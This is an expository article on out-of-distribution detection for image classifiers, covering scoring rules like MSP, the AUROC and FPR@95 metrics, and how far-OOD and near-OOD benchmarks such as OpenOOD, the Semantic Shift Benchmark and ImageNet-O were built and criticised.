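# Near-OOD benchmarks and the OpenOOD evaluation suite

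## Out-of-distribution detection and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that fall outside what a machine-learning model learned to handle. For an image classifier, this usually means spotting images that belong to none of its training classes. Researchers test a detector by mixing ordinary test images with images from elsewhere and measuring how well it tells the two apart. The results depend heavily on which outside images are used. Early tests used images that looked nothing like the training set, and detectors soon did very well on them. Near-OOD benchmarks use images that resemble the training classes. OpenOOD, an open-source evaluation suite from 2022, runs many detectors on both kinds of test under common rules.

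ImageNet-1K contains about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 object classes. One class is the sea lion, but none covers the northern elephant seal, which, unlike a sea lion, has no external ears. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) use this pair in *In or Out?* to explain which images they count as OOD. A classifier trained on ImageNet-1K can't label an elephant seal as "none of these". It outputs 1,000 probabilities that must add up to one, and it may well assign much of the probability to "sea lion". A detector is an extra rule meant to reject such images, so that the surrounding system can call a human, move to a safe state or make no prediction.

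An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the training classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines class membership by the image's true label. Bitterwolf and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an image is OOD only if no training-class object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. If aeroplanes are a training class, a picture labelled "sky" is still ID when it contains one.

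### Scores and thresholds

A detector has a scoring function S and a threshold τ. It accepts an image x as ID if S(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise. Some papers instead score how out-of-distribution an image looks and reverse the inequality, which is equivalent after multiplying the scores by −1.

The best-known score comes straight from the classifier's output. For each class k the classifier computes a raw number z_k, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

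p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these:

MSP(x) = max_k p(k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline that new detectors still have to beat. MSP is a post-hoc detector, meaning it works on a trained classifier without retraining. It relies on classifiers tending to give a lower top probability to images from outside the training distribution, which is not guaranteed. The top probability alone is a poor measure of confidence because the exponential in softmax inflates small differences between logits. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits already gives a top probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits,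 its average top probability was 91%.

On ImageNet-1K, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a detector has to lower its MSP threshold to 38% to accept 95% of ID images, both with a ResNet-50 (a standard convolutional network) and with a vision transformer. The detector therefore accepts an elephant seal as ID if the classifier calls it a sea lion with 40% probability.

Many later detectors keep the classifier and change only the score. Some compute the score from the logits. Max logit takes the largest z_k, and the energy score takes the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. Others use distances between features, the vector in the layer just before the logits. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images, while the Mahalanobis detector measures their distance to the average features of each class. ReAct and ASH alter the activations before computing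 a score. ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Accuracy is a bad way to compare detectors. If 99% of the test images are ID, a detector that labels every image ID is 99% accurate. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, which may differ between papers.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, with ties counting half. For example, if three ID images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD images score 0.6 and 0.3, the ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each threshold gives one point on this curve, with the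 false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The area under this curve equals the probability defined above.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so MSP could be useful in the noise experiment although it averaged 91% on noise. Real digits usually scored even higher, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90%.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

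A toy case shows how the two numbers move together. Let ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean d and OOD scores a normal distribution with mean 0, both with variance 1. The difference between a random ID score and a random OOD score is then normal with mean d and variance 2, and the chance that it is positive is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For the other metric, 95% of ID scores lie above d − 1.645, so that is the threshold. An OOD score exceeds it with probability

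FPR@95 = Φ(1.645 − d)

| Separation d | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 74% |
| 2 | 92% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 96% | 20% |
| 3 | 98% | 9% |

In the toy case, a detector with an AUROC of 76% accepts about three quarters of the OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel label the range from 70% to 80% "fair", in a footnote that they call debatable. At the other end of the table, a two-point rise in AUROC, from 96% to 98%, cuts the accepted OOD images by more than half.

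Real scores may not be normally distributed, and MSP scores can't be, because with 1,000 classes they always lie between 0.001 and 1. When the ID and OOD distributions differ in shape or spread, AUROC and FPR@95 no longer determine each other. For example, if the ID scores and d = 2.5 stay the same but the OOD scores have twice the standard deviation (2 instead of 1), AUROC falls to 87% and FPR@95 is 33%. Two equally wide normal distributions with the same AUROC would give an FPR@95 of 53%. One detector can therefore beat another on AUROC and lose to it on FPR@95, even when both metrics are computed correctly.

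Neither metric takes account of how rare OOD images are. *What Information Matters?*, a paper on OOD detection in graph data, warns that *What Information Matters?* (2026)

AUROC can look too good when OOD inputs are rare. In the toy case, the good detector has d = 2.5 and an AUROC of 96%. If its threshold accepts 95% of ID images and it receives 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, it catches about 80 of the OOD images but also rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID images. Only about one in seven of the images it rejects is therefore OOD. Papers often add a third metric, the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which, unlike AUROC, depends on the mix of ID and OOD images.

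### Which images count as the positives

The meaning of "false positive rate" depends on which class is counted as positive, and researchers have never agreed on which it should be. Bitterwolf and colleagues count ID images as positives, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts as ID. This gives the definition of FPR@95 above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) used the term the same way in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, where they reported that their detector, ODIN, cut the rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

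In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues instead treat OOD images as the positives because, they argue, machine learning conventionally gives that role to the anomaly. A false positive is then an ID image that the detector wrongly rejects, and FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. In *OpenOOD*, the 2022 paper on the suite's first version, Yang, Wang and colleagues counted ID images as the positives.

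AUROC does not change if we both reverse the labels and negate the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel prove this by noting that if S is a score from one group and E a score from the other, then P(S > E) = P(−E > −S).

FPR@95 can change a lot depending on which class counts as positive. In the toy case with equal variances, both readings give Φ(1.645 − d) by symmetry. When the OOD scores are widely spread, the same detector lets through 33% of OOD images on the first reading and rejects 79% of ID images on the second.

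The README of the OpenOOD (2022) code repository lists datasets and methods but doesn't define FPR@95, so readers have to rely on the v1.5 paper's convention to interpret the suite's figures for that metric. Fortunately, the main results in that paper are AUROCs.

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers cite one another while switching between the two readings of FPR@95 without explanation. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark modelled on OpenOOD, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class but define FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. If "correctly classified" means accepted as ID, FPR@95 would be 5% for every detector, so they presumably mean the other reading. Both conventions were still in use in 2026. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a reinforcement learning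 benchmark, sets the threshold on the anomalous inputs, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) sets it on the ID inputs.

A practical reason to fix the threshold on ID images is that anyone deploying a classifier already has some and can find the 95% point from them alone. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images would require a sample of OOD inputs, which nobody can list in advance.

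### Two kinds of shift, and two senses of "near"

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) formally defines semantic shift and covariate shift. Under semantic shift, the training and test data share no labels, as when a model trained on sea lions but not elephant seals is tested on elephant seals. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same, as when the same model is tested on blurred photographs of sea lions.

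Standard OOD detection concerns semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should still accept covariate-shifted images of trained classes, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog something unknown. Tests of full-spectrum detection include such images as ID. By contrast, failure detection, a rival task, counts an image as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly, so the detector should reject a blurred sea lion that the classifier gets wrong. Gutbrod and colleagues want medical detectors to separate covariate-shifted images from ordinary ones too, because training data are often scarce and a classifier may not cope with a change of equipment. For a classifier trained on MRI scans, they class CT scans of the same group of patients as near-OOD, although the diagnoses have not changed.

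The line between the shifts also depends on what the classifier has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles. A cat is a new class by its label, but the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is just an unusual-looking animal.

The terms "near" and "far" are even less precise. A near-OOD image can be one that resembles the training classes in meaning, as an elephant seal resembles a sea lion, or one that detectors find hard to reject. OpenOOD v1.5 uses both senses, grouping its OOD datasets by content when the training set is a CIFAR dataset and by measured difficulty when it is ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues explain that ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that there is no clear way to say which other classes are close in meaning. The first version of OpenOOD defined near-OOD data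 as having only semantic shift and far-OOD data as also having an obvious change of style. Under that definition, pictures of clothing counted as near-OOD for a classifier of handwritten digits because they share a similar background.

How a benchmark defines "near" affects what its results can show. If near means similar in meaning to the training classes, the claim that near-OOD images are harder to detect can turn out to be false. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that MSP on a ResNet-18 classifier had an AUROC of 80.3% on the near-OOD group and 77.8% on the far-OOD group of digits, textures and scenes, so the near group was easier. If near means hard for detectors, as on ImageNet, the near group scores lower because the benchmark's makers sorted the datasets by difficulty, and only the size of the gap is informative. Difficulty also depends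 on the classifiers and detectors tested, so a dataset can stop being near in this sense without any change to its images.

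## Far-OOD dataset pairs and how they became easy

The quickest way to build an OOD test is to train a classifier on one existing dataset and use images from an unrelated one as the OOD data. Hendrycks and Gimpel set this pattern in their baseline paper. Earlier anomaly-detection work had often used low-quality or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and reusing public datasets made evaluation easier. Distant datasets also need less checking because, as Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues note in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), the risk of accidentally including training classes grows a lot when the OOD images come from similar categories.

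Hendrycks and Gimpel trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the photographs, they used scenes from the SUN dataset and random noise as OOD data. For the digits, they used other handwritten characters, printed characters, greyscale photographs and noise. MSP already did well, with an AUROC against SUN scenes of 95% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on CIFAR-100. On digits, it scored 96% against the handwritten characters and 85% against the printed ones. The paper also included a harder kind of test, with new classes from the same source, but only for text. When a classifier was trained on 15 newsgroups and tested on posts from five others, MSP scored 75%. It scored 92% and 95% on held-out subjects in news stories, so new classes from the same source weren't always hard to detect.

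*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the ODIN paper, added image sets that many later papers reused. Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes) and LSUN (ten kinds of scene) each supplied two sets, one cropped and one shrunk to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels. The fifth set was a shrunken version of iSUN, another collection of scenes. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and changes every pixel slightly to raise the top probability. With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of at least 98% on all five sets. The constant and the size of the pixel change were tuned separately for each OOD set using 1,000 of its images, which nobody has in deployment, though the paper reports that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant.

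A less well-known experiment in the same paper used a DenseNet trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes, with the other 20 as OOD data. MSP had an AUROC of 76.6% on the held-out classes and 77.5% on the unrelated, shrunken LSUN scenes. ODIN raised the LSUN score to 91.8% but the held-out score only to 77.8%.

### Telling datasets apart without recognising anything

Another popular pair was CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. This pair was nearly solved by 2020, when *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) reported an AUROC of 99.8%. The detector, also called CSI, uses a network trained without class labels to match altered copies of the same image and keep rotated copies apart.

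Tack and colleagues also tried a detector with no neural network at all. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, a quantity called total variation, and measures how far an image's total lies from the average over the M training images:

TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)², summed over neighbouring pixels i and j

score(x) = | TV(x) − (1/M) Σ_m TV(x_m) |

A high score means an image is unusually rough or smooth. The table gives AUROCs, in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. The MSP column is for an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier.

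| OOD images | Smoothness score | MSP | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 | 99.8 |
| LSUN, resized | 95.7 | 90.7 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet, resized | 90.5 | 88.3 | 97.6 |
| LSUN, fixed | 44.1 | 87.5 | 90.3 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 52.8 | 87.4 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 | 89.2 |

The smoothness score comes within three points of a trained classifier on house numbers and beats the classifier on the resized sets from the ODIN paper. It performs close to chance on CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's in everything but their classes.

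The resized sets were so easy because a faulty resizing step had added artificial noise to the images, as Tack and colleagues found. To shrink a photograph properly, a program has to average the pixels that fall into each new one. If it keeps only every eighth pixel, for example, foliage or brickwork turns into speckle, with big jumps between neighbouring pixels. A detector can reject speckled images regardless of what they show.

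The "fixed" rows use new sets that Tack and colleagues made with a standard resizing function. They also drew different source images, so the comparison isn't a perfect before-and-after, but that change alone is very unlikely to explain why the smoothness score on LSUN fell from 96% to below chance. The real detectors also did worse, by different amounts. On LSUN, a detector based on predicting how far an image has been rotated fell from 89.2% to 77.7%, while MSP, which had scored about the same on the faulty images, lost only three points.

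A year earlier, Ahmed and Courville (2019) ran a similar check in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 in each colour channel and flagged images with a low likelihood. The mixture's average precision, an estimate of AUPR, was 97% on cropped Tiny ImageNet and at least 99% on each of the three shrunken sets. Guessing gives about 50% on these pairs. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time instead, the mixture averaged 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

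It also did badly on the cropped LSUN scenes, at 58%. Many of those crops are patches of nearly uniform colour, and a short calculation shows why they slip through. Suppose training pixels follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², and pixels from the flat crops have the same mean but a smaller variance s². The average log-likelihood of a pixel from the crops is

−½ log(2πσ²) − s²/(2σ²)

For a training pixel, the last term is −½, so whenever s is smaller than σ, the flat crops look more typical of the training data than the training data itself. Ahmed and Courville found that a simple measure of how much edge an image contains raised the score on these crops to about 87.5%.

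### The four ImageNet-scale sets

CIFAR images are tiny and cover few classes. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) argued that methods developed on them might not work for systems such as self-driving cars, which see larger images and many more categories. To test this, they trained a ResNet on random subsets of ImageNet-1K. As the number of classes grew from 50 to 1,000, the average FPR@95 of MSP rose from 17% to 77%. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites the paper as evidence that CIFAR methods may not carry over to ImageNet.

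With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, Huang and Li put together four OOD sets:

- **iNaturalist:** 10,000 photographs of plants, from 110 classes that ImageNet-1K lacks.
- **SUN:** 10,000 scenes from 50 nature-related categories, such as forest and iceberg.
- **Places:** 10,000 more scenes, from 50 categories of another scene dataset.
- **Textures:** all 5,640 images of a dataset of surface patterns.

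Huang and Li chose the plant and scene categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1K, although later checks still found training-class objects in Places and Textures. The sets were convenient because the code and data were public, and anyone with an ImageNet classifier could test a new detector without first training on small images. Later papers reported results on the same four datasets, so researchers could easily claim progress, and it became awkward to leave the datasets out.

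Their own detector, MOS, sorts the 1,000 classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and gives each group an extra "others" class. A photograph of a dog should get a low "others" probability in the animal group, while an OOD image should get a high one in every group. MOS therefore rejects an image if even its lowest "others" probability is high. MOS requires retraining the classifier's last layer. On the same ResNet-101, the average AUROC was 79.3% for MSP and 90.1% for MOS.

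Post-hoc detectors soon did better with standard classifiers. In the published results that the website OpenCodePapers collects for SUN, FPR@95 with a ResNet-50 fell from 35.2% for DICE in late 2021 to 19.5% for LINe in early 2023.

Then researchers switched to vision–language models, which match images to text. The best known, CLIP, learned from 400 million captioned images. The MCM detector compares an image with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the largest value. This is essentially MSP without a trained output layer. NegLabel adds a large vocabulary of words unrelated to the class names and measures how much of the image's similarity goes to the class names rather than to these extra words.

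The table below shows the percentage of OOD images that each detector accepts (FPR@95). The first two rows come from Huang and Li. The MCM row comes from *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026), and the NegLabel row from *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026). SUPREME, which adapts CLIP using ID training data, appears in a comparison in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

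| Detector and model | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ResNet-101 | 63.7 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 77.0 |
| MOS, ResNet-101 | 9.3 | 40.6 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 40.0 |
| MCM, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 30.9 | 37.7 | 44.8 | 57.9 | 42.8 |
| NegLabel, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 31.8 | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SUPREME, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 8.3 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 26.8 | 20.3 |

SUPREME's average AUROC is 95.5%. In March 2026, Xu and colleagues reported that their method, InterNeg, improves on existing ones by 0.8 points of AUROC and 3.5 points of FPR@95.

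The plants are therefore easy to detect, but Places and Textures are harder, and the detectors in the table still accept at least a quarter of their images. Some of those images contain training classes, so accepting them isn't always a mistake. Far-OOD detection is even easier when the training classes cover a narrow subject. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 99.6% when the ID dataset contains only birds, cars, food or pets.

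It is hard to say how much of the progress came from better detectors, because the models changed too. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, MSP averages an AUROC of 81.6% on a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet, hardly better than on Huang and Li's ResNet. The energy score rose from 82.7% on the ResNet to 91.5% on the CLIP model.

### The argument that far-OOD tests measure the wrong thing

Ahmed and Courville want detectors to flag semantic shift and ignore covariate shift, such as a change of camera or image compression. Their main objection is that two unrelated datasets differ in both ways, even if every image is resized perfectly, so a detector can score well by reacting to differences it should ignore. Every dataset also has quirks from how it was collected, and Ahmed and Courville suspect that the field may be "only getting better at distinguishing such idiosyncrasies".

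Which differences matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should still identify it as a bed. A test that calls a whole dataset OOD without naming the task doesn't specify which differences are relevant. It can also count correct answers as errors. Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes, so a CIFAR-10 detector is marked wrong when it accepts a Tiny ImageNet dog as in-distribution.

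Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out one class of a dataset at a time, training on the others and averaging the results, so that the in-distribution and OOD images come from the same source. MSP looks much weaker on this test, with an average precision of 35% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On 12 hound breeds from ImageNet, it got 24%, against 8% for guessing. Ahmed and Courville admit that holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a racetrack, so a detector could still react to the setting.

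The pixel experiments support part of this argument by showing that a detector can pass the old tests without recognising a new class. They don't show that detectors built on classifiers pass them that way. MSP's results barely changed when Tack and colleagues removed the resizing artifacts from ImageNet, so it can't have relied on them much. The four ImageNet-scale sets avoid most of the class overlap that Ahmed and Courville criticised, but they still mix class differences with other differences. A landscape or a close-up of a woven surface differs from a typical ImageNet photograph in much more than its class.

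### Why keep the easy tests

Deployed systems do receive plainly wrong inputs, such as images from a covered lens, corrupted files, or a document uploaded to an app that identifies plants. Detectors can fail on these obvious cases. In the ODIN paper, MSP on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 99% of pure Gaussian noise images, despite an AUROC of 84%. ODIN reduced this to 1%. Even Ahmed and Courville allow that the old tests may have some value as a preliminary check and for diagnosing odd failures.

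One such failure would have been easy to miss in tests that used only similar images. PixelCNN++ and Glow estimate how probable an image is, and a detector can use that estimate as its score. In results that Tack and colleagues collected for models trained on CIFAR-10, PixelCNN++ had an AUROC of 53% against CIFAR-100 and Glow had 58%, which would suggest only that they were weak detectors. Against images of house numbers, both had an AUROC of 8%, meaning that they rated the house number as more probable than the CIFAR-10 image in more than nine out of ten pairs.

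The old pairs remain in use. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (November 2026), an introduction to the field, still lists CIFAR-10 against SVHN and ImageNet against iNaturalist among the common combinations. Newer models can also fail on far-OOD images. In one test in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), an unadjusted detector accepted 94% of Textures images as in-distribution with the vision–language model SigLIP2, compared with 32% with CLIP.

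## Near-OOD test sets built from related classes or from a model's mistakes

When OOD images come from an unrelated dataset, a detector can use too many clues besides the class. Researchers have tried to remove those clues in two ways. One is to choose OOD classes related to the training classes, ideally with photographs from the same source. The other is to run a trained classifier over a large pool of images and keep those it confidently mistakes for a training class.

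### Holding out some of a dataset's classes

The easiest way to get OOD images from the same source as the training images is to train on some classes of a dataset and test on the rest. Ahmed and Courville held out one class at a time. The more common splits come from open-set recognition, a related field in which a model has to classify known classes and reject unknown ones. On MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on six classes and the other four are OOD. On Tiny ImageNet, it trains on 20 classes and has to reject the other 180. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it trains on CIFAR-10's four vehicle classes and has to reject 10 or 50 animal classes from CIFAR-100. The classes are chosen at random, so researchers usually average results over five splits.

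The traditional measure of how hard such a split is, called openness, appears in *Open-set Recognition via Augmentation-based Similarity Learning* (2022) in this form:

openness = 1 − √( 2 N_train / (N_test + N_target) )

N_train is the number of training classes, N_target is the number of known classes at test time (normally equal to N_train), and N_test is the total number of test classes, known and unknown. With six known and four unknown classes, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13.4%.

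In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) compare the published MSP results on these splits with those of a better-trained classifier that uses max logit as its score. The last two columns are AUROCs, in percent.

| Test | Known / unknown classes | Openness | MSP, as published | Max logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 97.8 | 99.3 |
| SVHN | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 88.6 | 97.1 |
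| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13.4% | 67.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33.3% | 81.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 62.9% | 80.5 | 96.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57.4% | 57.7 | 83.0 |

Openness is a poor guide to difficulty. Three of the tests have the same openness, yet MSP's scores on them range from 68% to 98%. The formula uses only the number of classes, but difficulty also depends on how similar the classes look, as *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) acknowledges. When Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen OOD classes raised openness from 18% to 59% but lowered performance by only about 0.6%.

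The last column shows how much the result depends on the classifier. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and a switch from MSP to max logit added 26 points on CIFAR-10. Across these tests, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's ordinary accuracy and its AUROC on unknown classes. A new detector can therefore look better than the baseline only because its developers trained their network more carefully.

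Hold-out splits control for camera, resolution and collection method, at least when all the classes come from one dataset. But each split needs a new classifier trained on only a handful of classes, so researchers can't use these splits to test an off-the-shelf ImageNet classifier. A random split also doesn't guarantee that the held-out classes are close to the others. With so few classes, it's also unclear what the classifier should have learned to treat as new. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a model trained on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks that has to reject bicycles, bees, porcupines and babies. It could do so by using low-level differences that have little to do with the class.

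### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and a measure of nearness

Pairing two related datasets avoids holding out any training classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image format but no classes in common, though the distinctions between some of their classes are fine. For example, CIFAR-10's truck class covers only big trucks, so a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 counts as OOD.

How near are the two datasets? Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a way to measure it, the confusion log probability (CLP). They first train an ensemble of N classifiers on both datasets together, with all the ID and OOD classes as possible answers. They then show the ensemble held-out OOD images and record how much probability it gives to the ID classes. For an image x and a class k, the ensemble's average probability is

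c_k(x) = (1/N) Σ_j p_j(k | x)

and for a set D of OOD images,

CLP(D) = log( (1/|D|) Σ_{x in D} Σ_{k in ID} c_k(x) )

The value in the outer brackets is the average probability, according to the ensemble, that an OOD image belongs to an ID class. The highest possible CLP is 0, which occurs when this probability is 1 for every OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, leopards have a CLP of −1.93, or a probability of about 15% if the logarithm is natural. The ensemble confuses them with classes such as cat and dog. Oak trees have a CLP of −5.34, or about 0.5%.

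Winkens and colleagues computed the CLP with five ResNet-34 classifiers. The table gives the CLP range across the OOD classes in each pair and the AUROCs of three detectors. The last detector uses contrastive training, which teaches a network to match altered copies of the same image and distinguish them from other images.

| ID dataset, OOD dataset | CLP of the OOD classes | As a probability | MSP | Mahalanobis | Contrastive |
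|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1% to 7% | 77.1 | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 86.4 | 88.2 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

Results depend a lot on which CIFAR dataset is ID. When CIFAR-100 is ID and CIFAR-10 is OOD, all three detectors score within about a point of each other, although one of them beats MSP by almost ten points on house numbers. When CIFAR-10 is ID, the CIFAR-100 test set mixes near and far classes, from pickup trucks to oak trees, so the average score doesn't show how badly detectors do on the near ones. Without contrastive training, the AUROC for the classes most like CIFAR-10's was worse than chance. Contrastive training added 18 points on images with a CLP between −5 and 0, but the detector still mistook some pickup trucks for trucks, buses for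 cars and cattle for dogs.

CLP is a better measure than openness because it reflects what the images look like. It is also better than comparing pixels directly, which Winkens and colleagues say can only identify nearly identical images. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses CLP to grade the difficulty of other dataset pairs.

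CLP also has weaknesses. It needs labelled OOD images for training, and its value depends on the ensemble used. Better classifiers would confuse leopards with cats less often, so the same leopard images would be rated as further from the in-distribution data. CLP also measures how well a network can separate the two sets of classes after training on both, whereas a detector is normally trained only on the in-distribution classes.

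### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues wanted larger tests with a clear definition of a new class, so they built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB). Its ImageNet part relies on WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. An elephant, for instance, is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, so every class has a place in the tree. The selection works as follows:

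1. Start with ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of ImageNet-21K with about 11,000 classes, and remove the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.
2. For each remaining class u and each training class k, count the steps between them along the branches of the tree. Call this d(u, k).
3. Add up the distances from u to all 1,000 training classes: D(u) = Σ_k d(u, k).
4. Sort the remaining classes by D and pick 1,000 with low totals as the "Hard" set and 1,000 with high totals as the "Easy" set.

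Each set has 50,000 images, as many as ImageNet-1K's own validation set. The hard set later became known as SSB-hard.

The total in step 3 measures how close a class is to the training classes as a whole, rather than to the nearest one. In a small tree, for example, the training classes might be three dog breeds and a guitar. The breeds hang from "dog", which hangs from "animal", while the guitar hangs from "instrument", which hangs from "artifact". "Animal" and "artifact" both hang from the root. A fourth dog breed is two steps from each of the other breeds and six from the guitar, so its total is 12. A violin is two steps from the guitar and six from each breed, so its total is 20. Both have a sibling among the training classes, but the method ranks the violin as much easier. On the real tree, it likewise favours classes from branches where ImageNet-1K already has many classes.

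The tree also doesn't encode appearance, but the ranking still works to some extent. With a ResNet-50, max logit had an AUROC of 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. ARPL, a detector that learns a point in feature space for each class to represent everything outside it, scored 79.3% and 74.0%. The gap of five to six points is about ten times the effect of adding 9,000 random classes.

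For the other parts of the benchmark, Vaze and colleagues went back to holding out classes, but within datasets that each cover a single subject: birds, cars or aircraft. A classifier trained on 100 bird species has a fair chance of learning what a species is, and so what a new one would look like. The bird dataset labels every image for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these labels over each species gives 312 frequencies, which can be compared to measure how similar two species look. They used this to sort the other 100 species into three groups of increasing similarity to the training species: 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard. Max logit had an AUROC of 88.3% on the easy species and 79.3% on the medium and hard ones combined.

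This design measures visible similarity, which WordNet can't do. But it depends on detailed labels that few datasets have, and each bird group contains only about 1,000 images. The design also rules out the usual starting point, an ImageNet classifier, because ImageNet contains some of the same birds, cars and aircraft. Vaze and colleagues instead started from a network trained on unlabeled images of scenes.

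In the ImageNet part, the easy and hard sets come from the same pool and have equal numbers of classes and images, so a difference in score must come from the choice of classes. However, the ImageNet part is so large that checking every image by hand for training-class objects is impractical. The vision transformer in the comparison did unusually well for its accuracy, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K before its final training on ImageNet-1K, so it had already seen classes that the test treats as new.

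Other ways of measuring similarity would give different test sets. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) used several techniques to sort ImageNet and Places classes into ID and OOD by meaning, and found that a detector's measured performance depends on which version of the benchmark is used.

### ImageNet-O: images that fool a ResNet-50

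The second approach selects images for difficulty, regardless of how the classes are related. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) created ImageNet-O because existing OOD sets for ImageNet, such as textures and scenes, were too different from it. They started from ImageNet-22K, the full collection, and removed everything belonging to ImageNet-1K, which left photographs of new classes from the same source.

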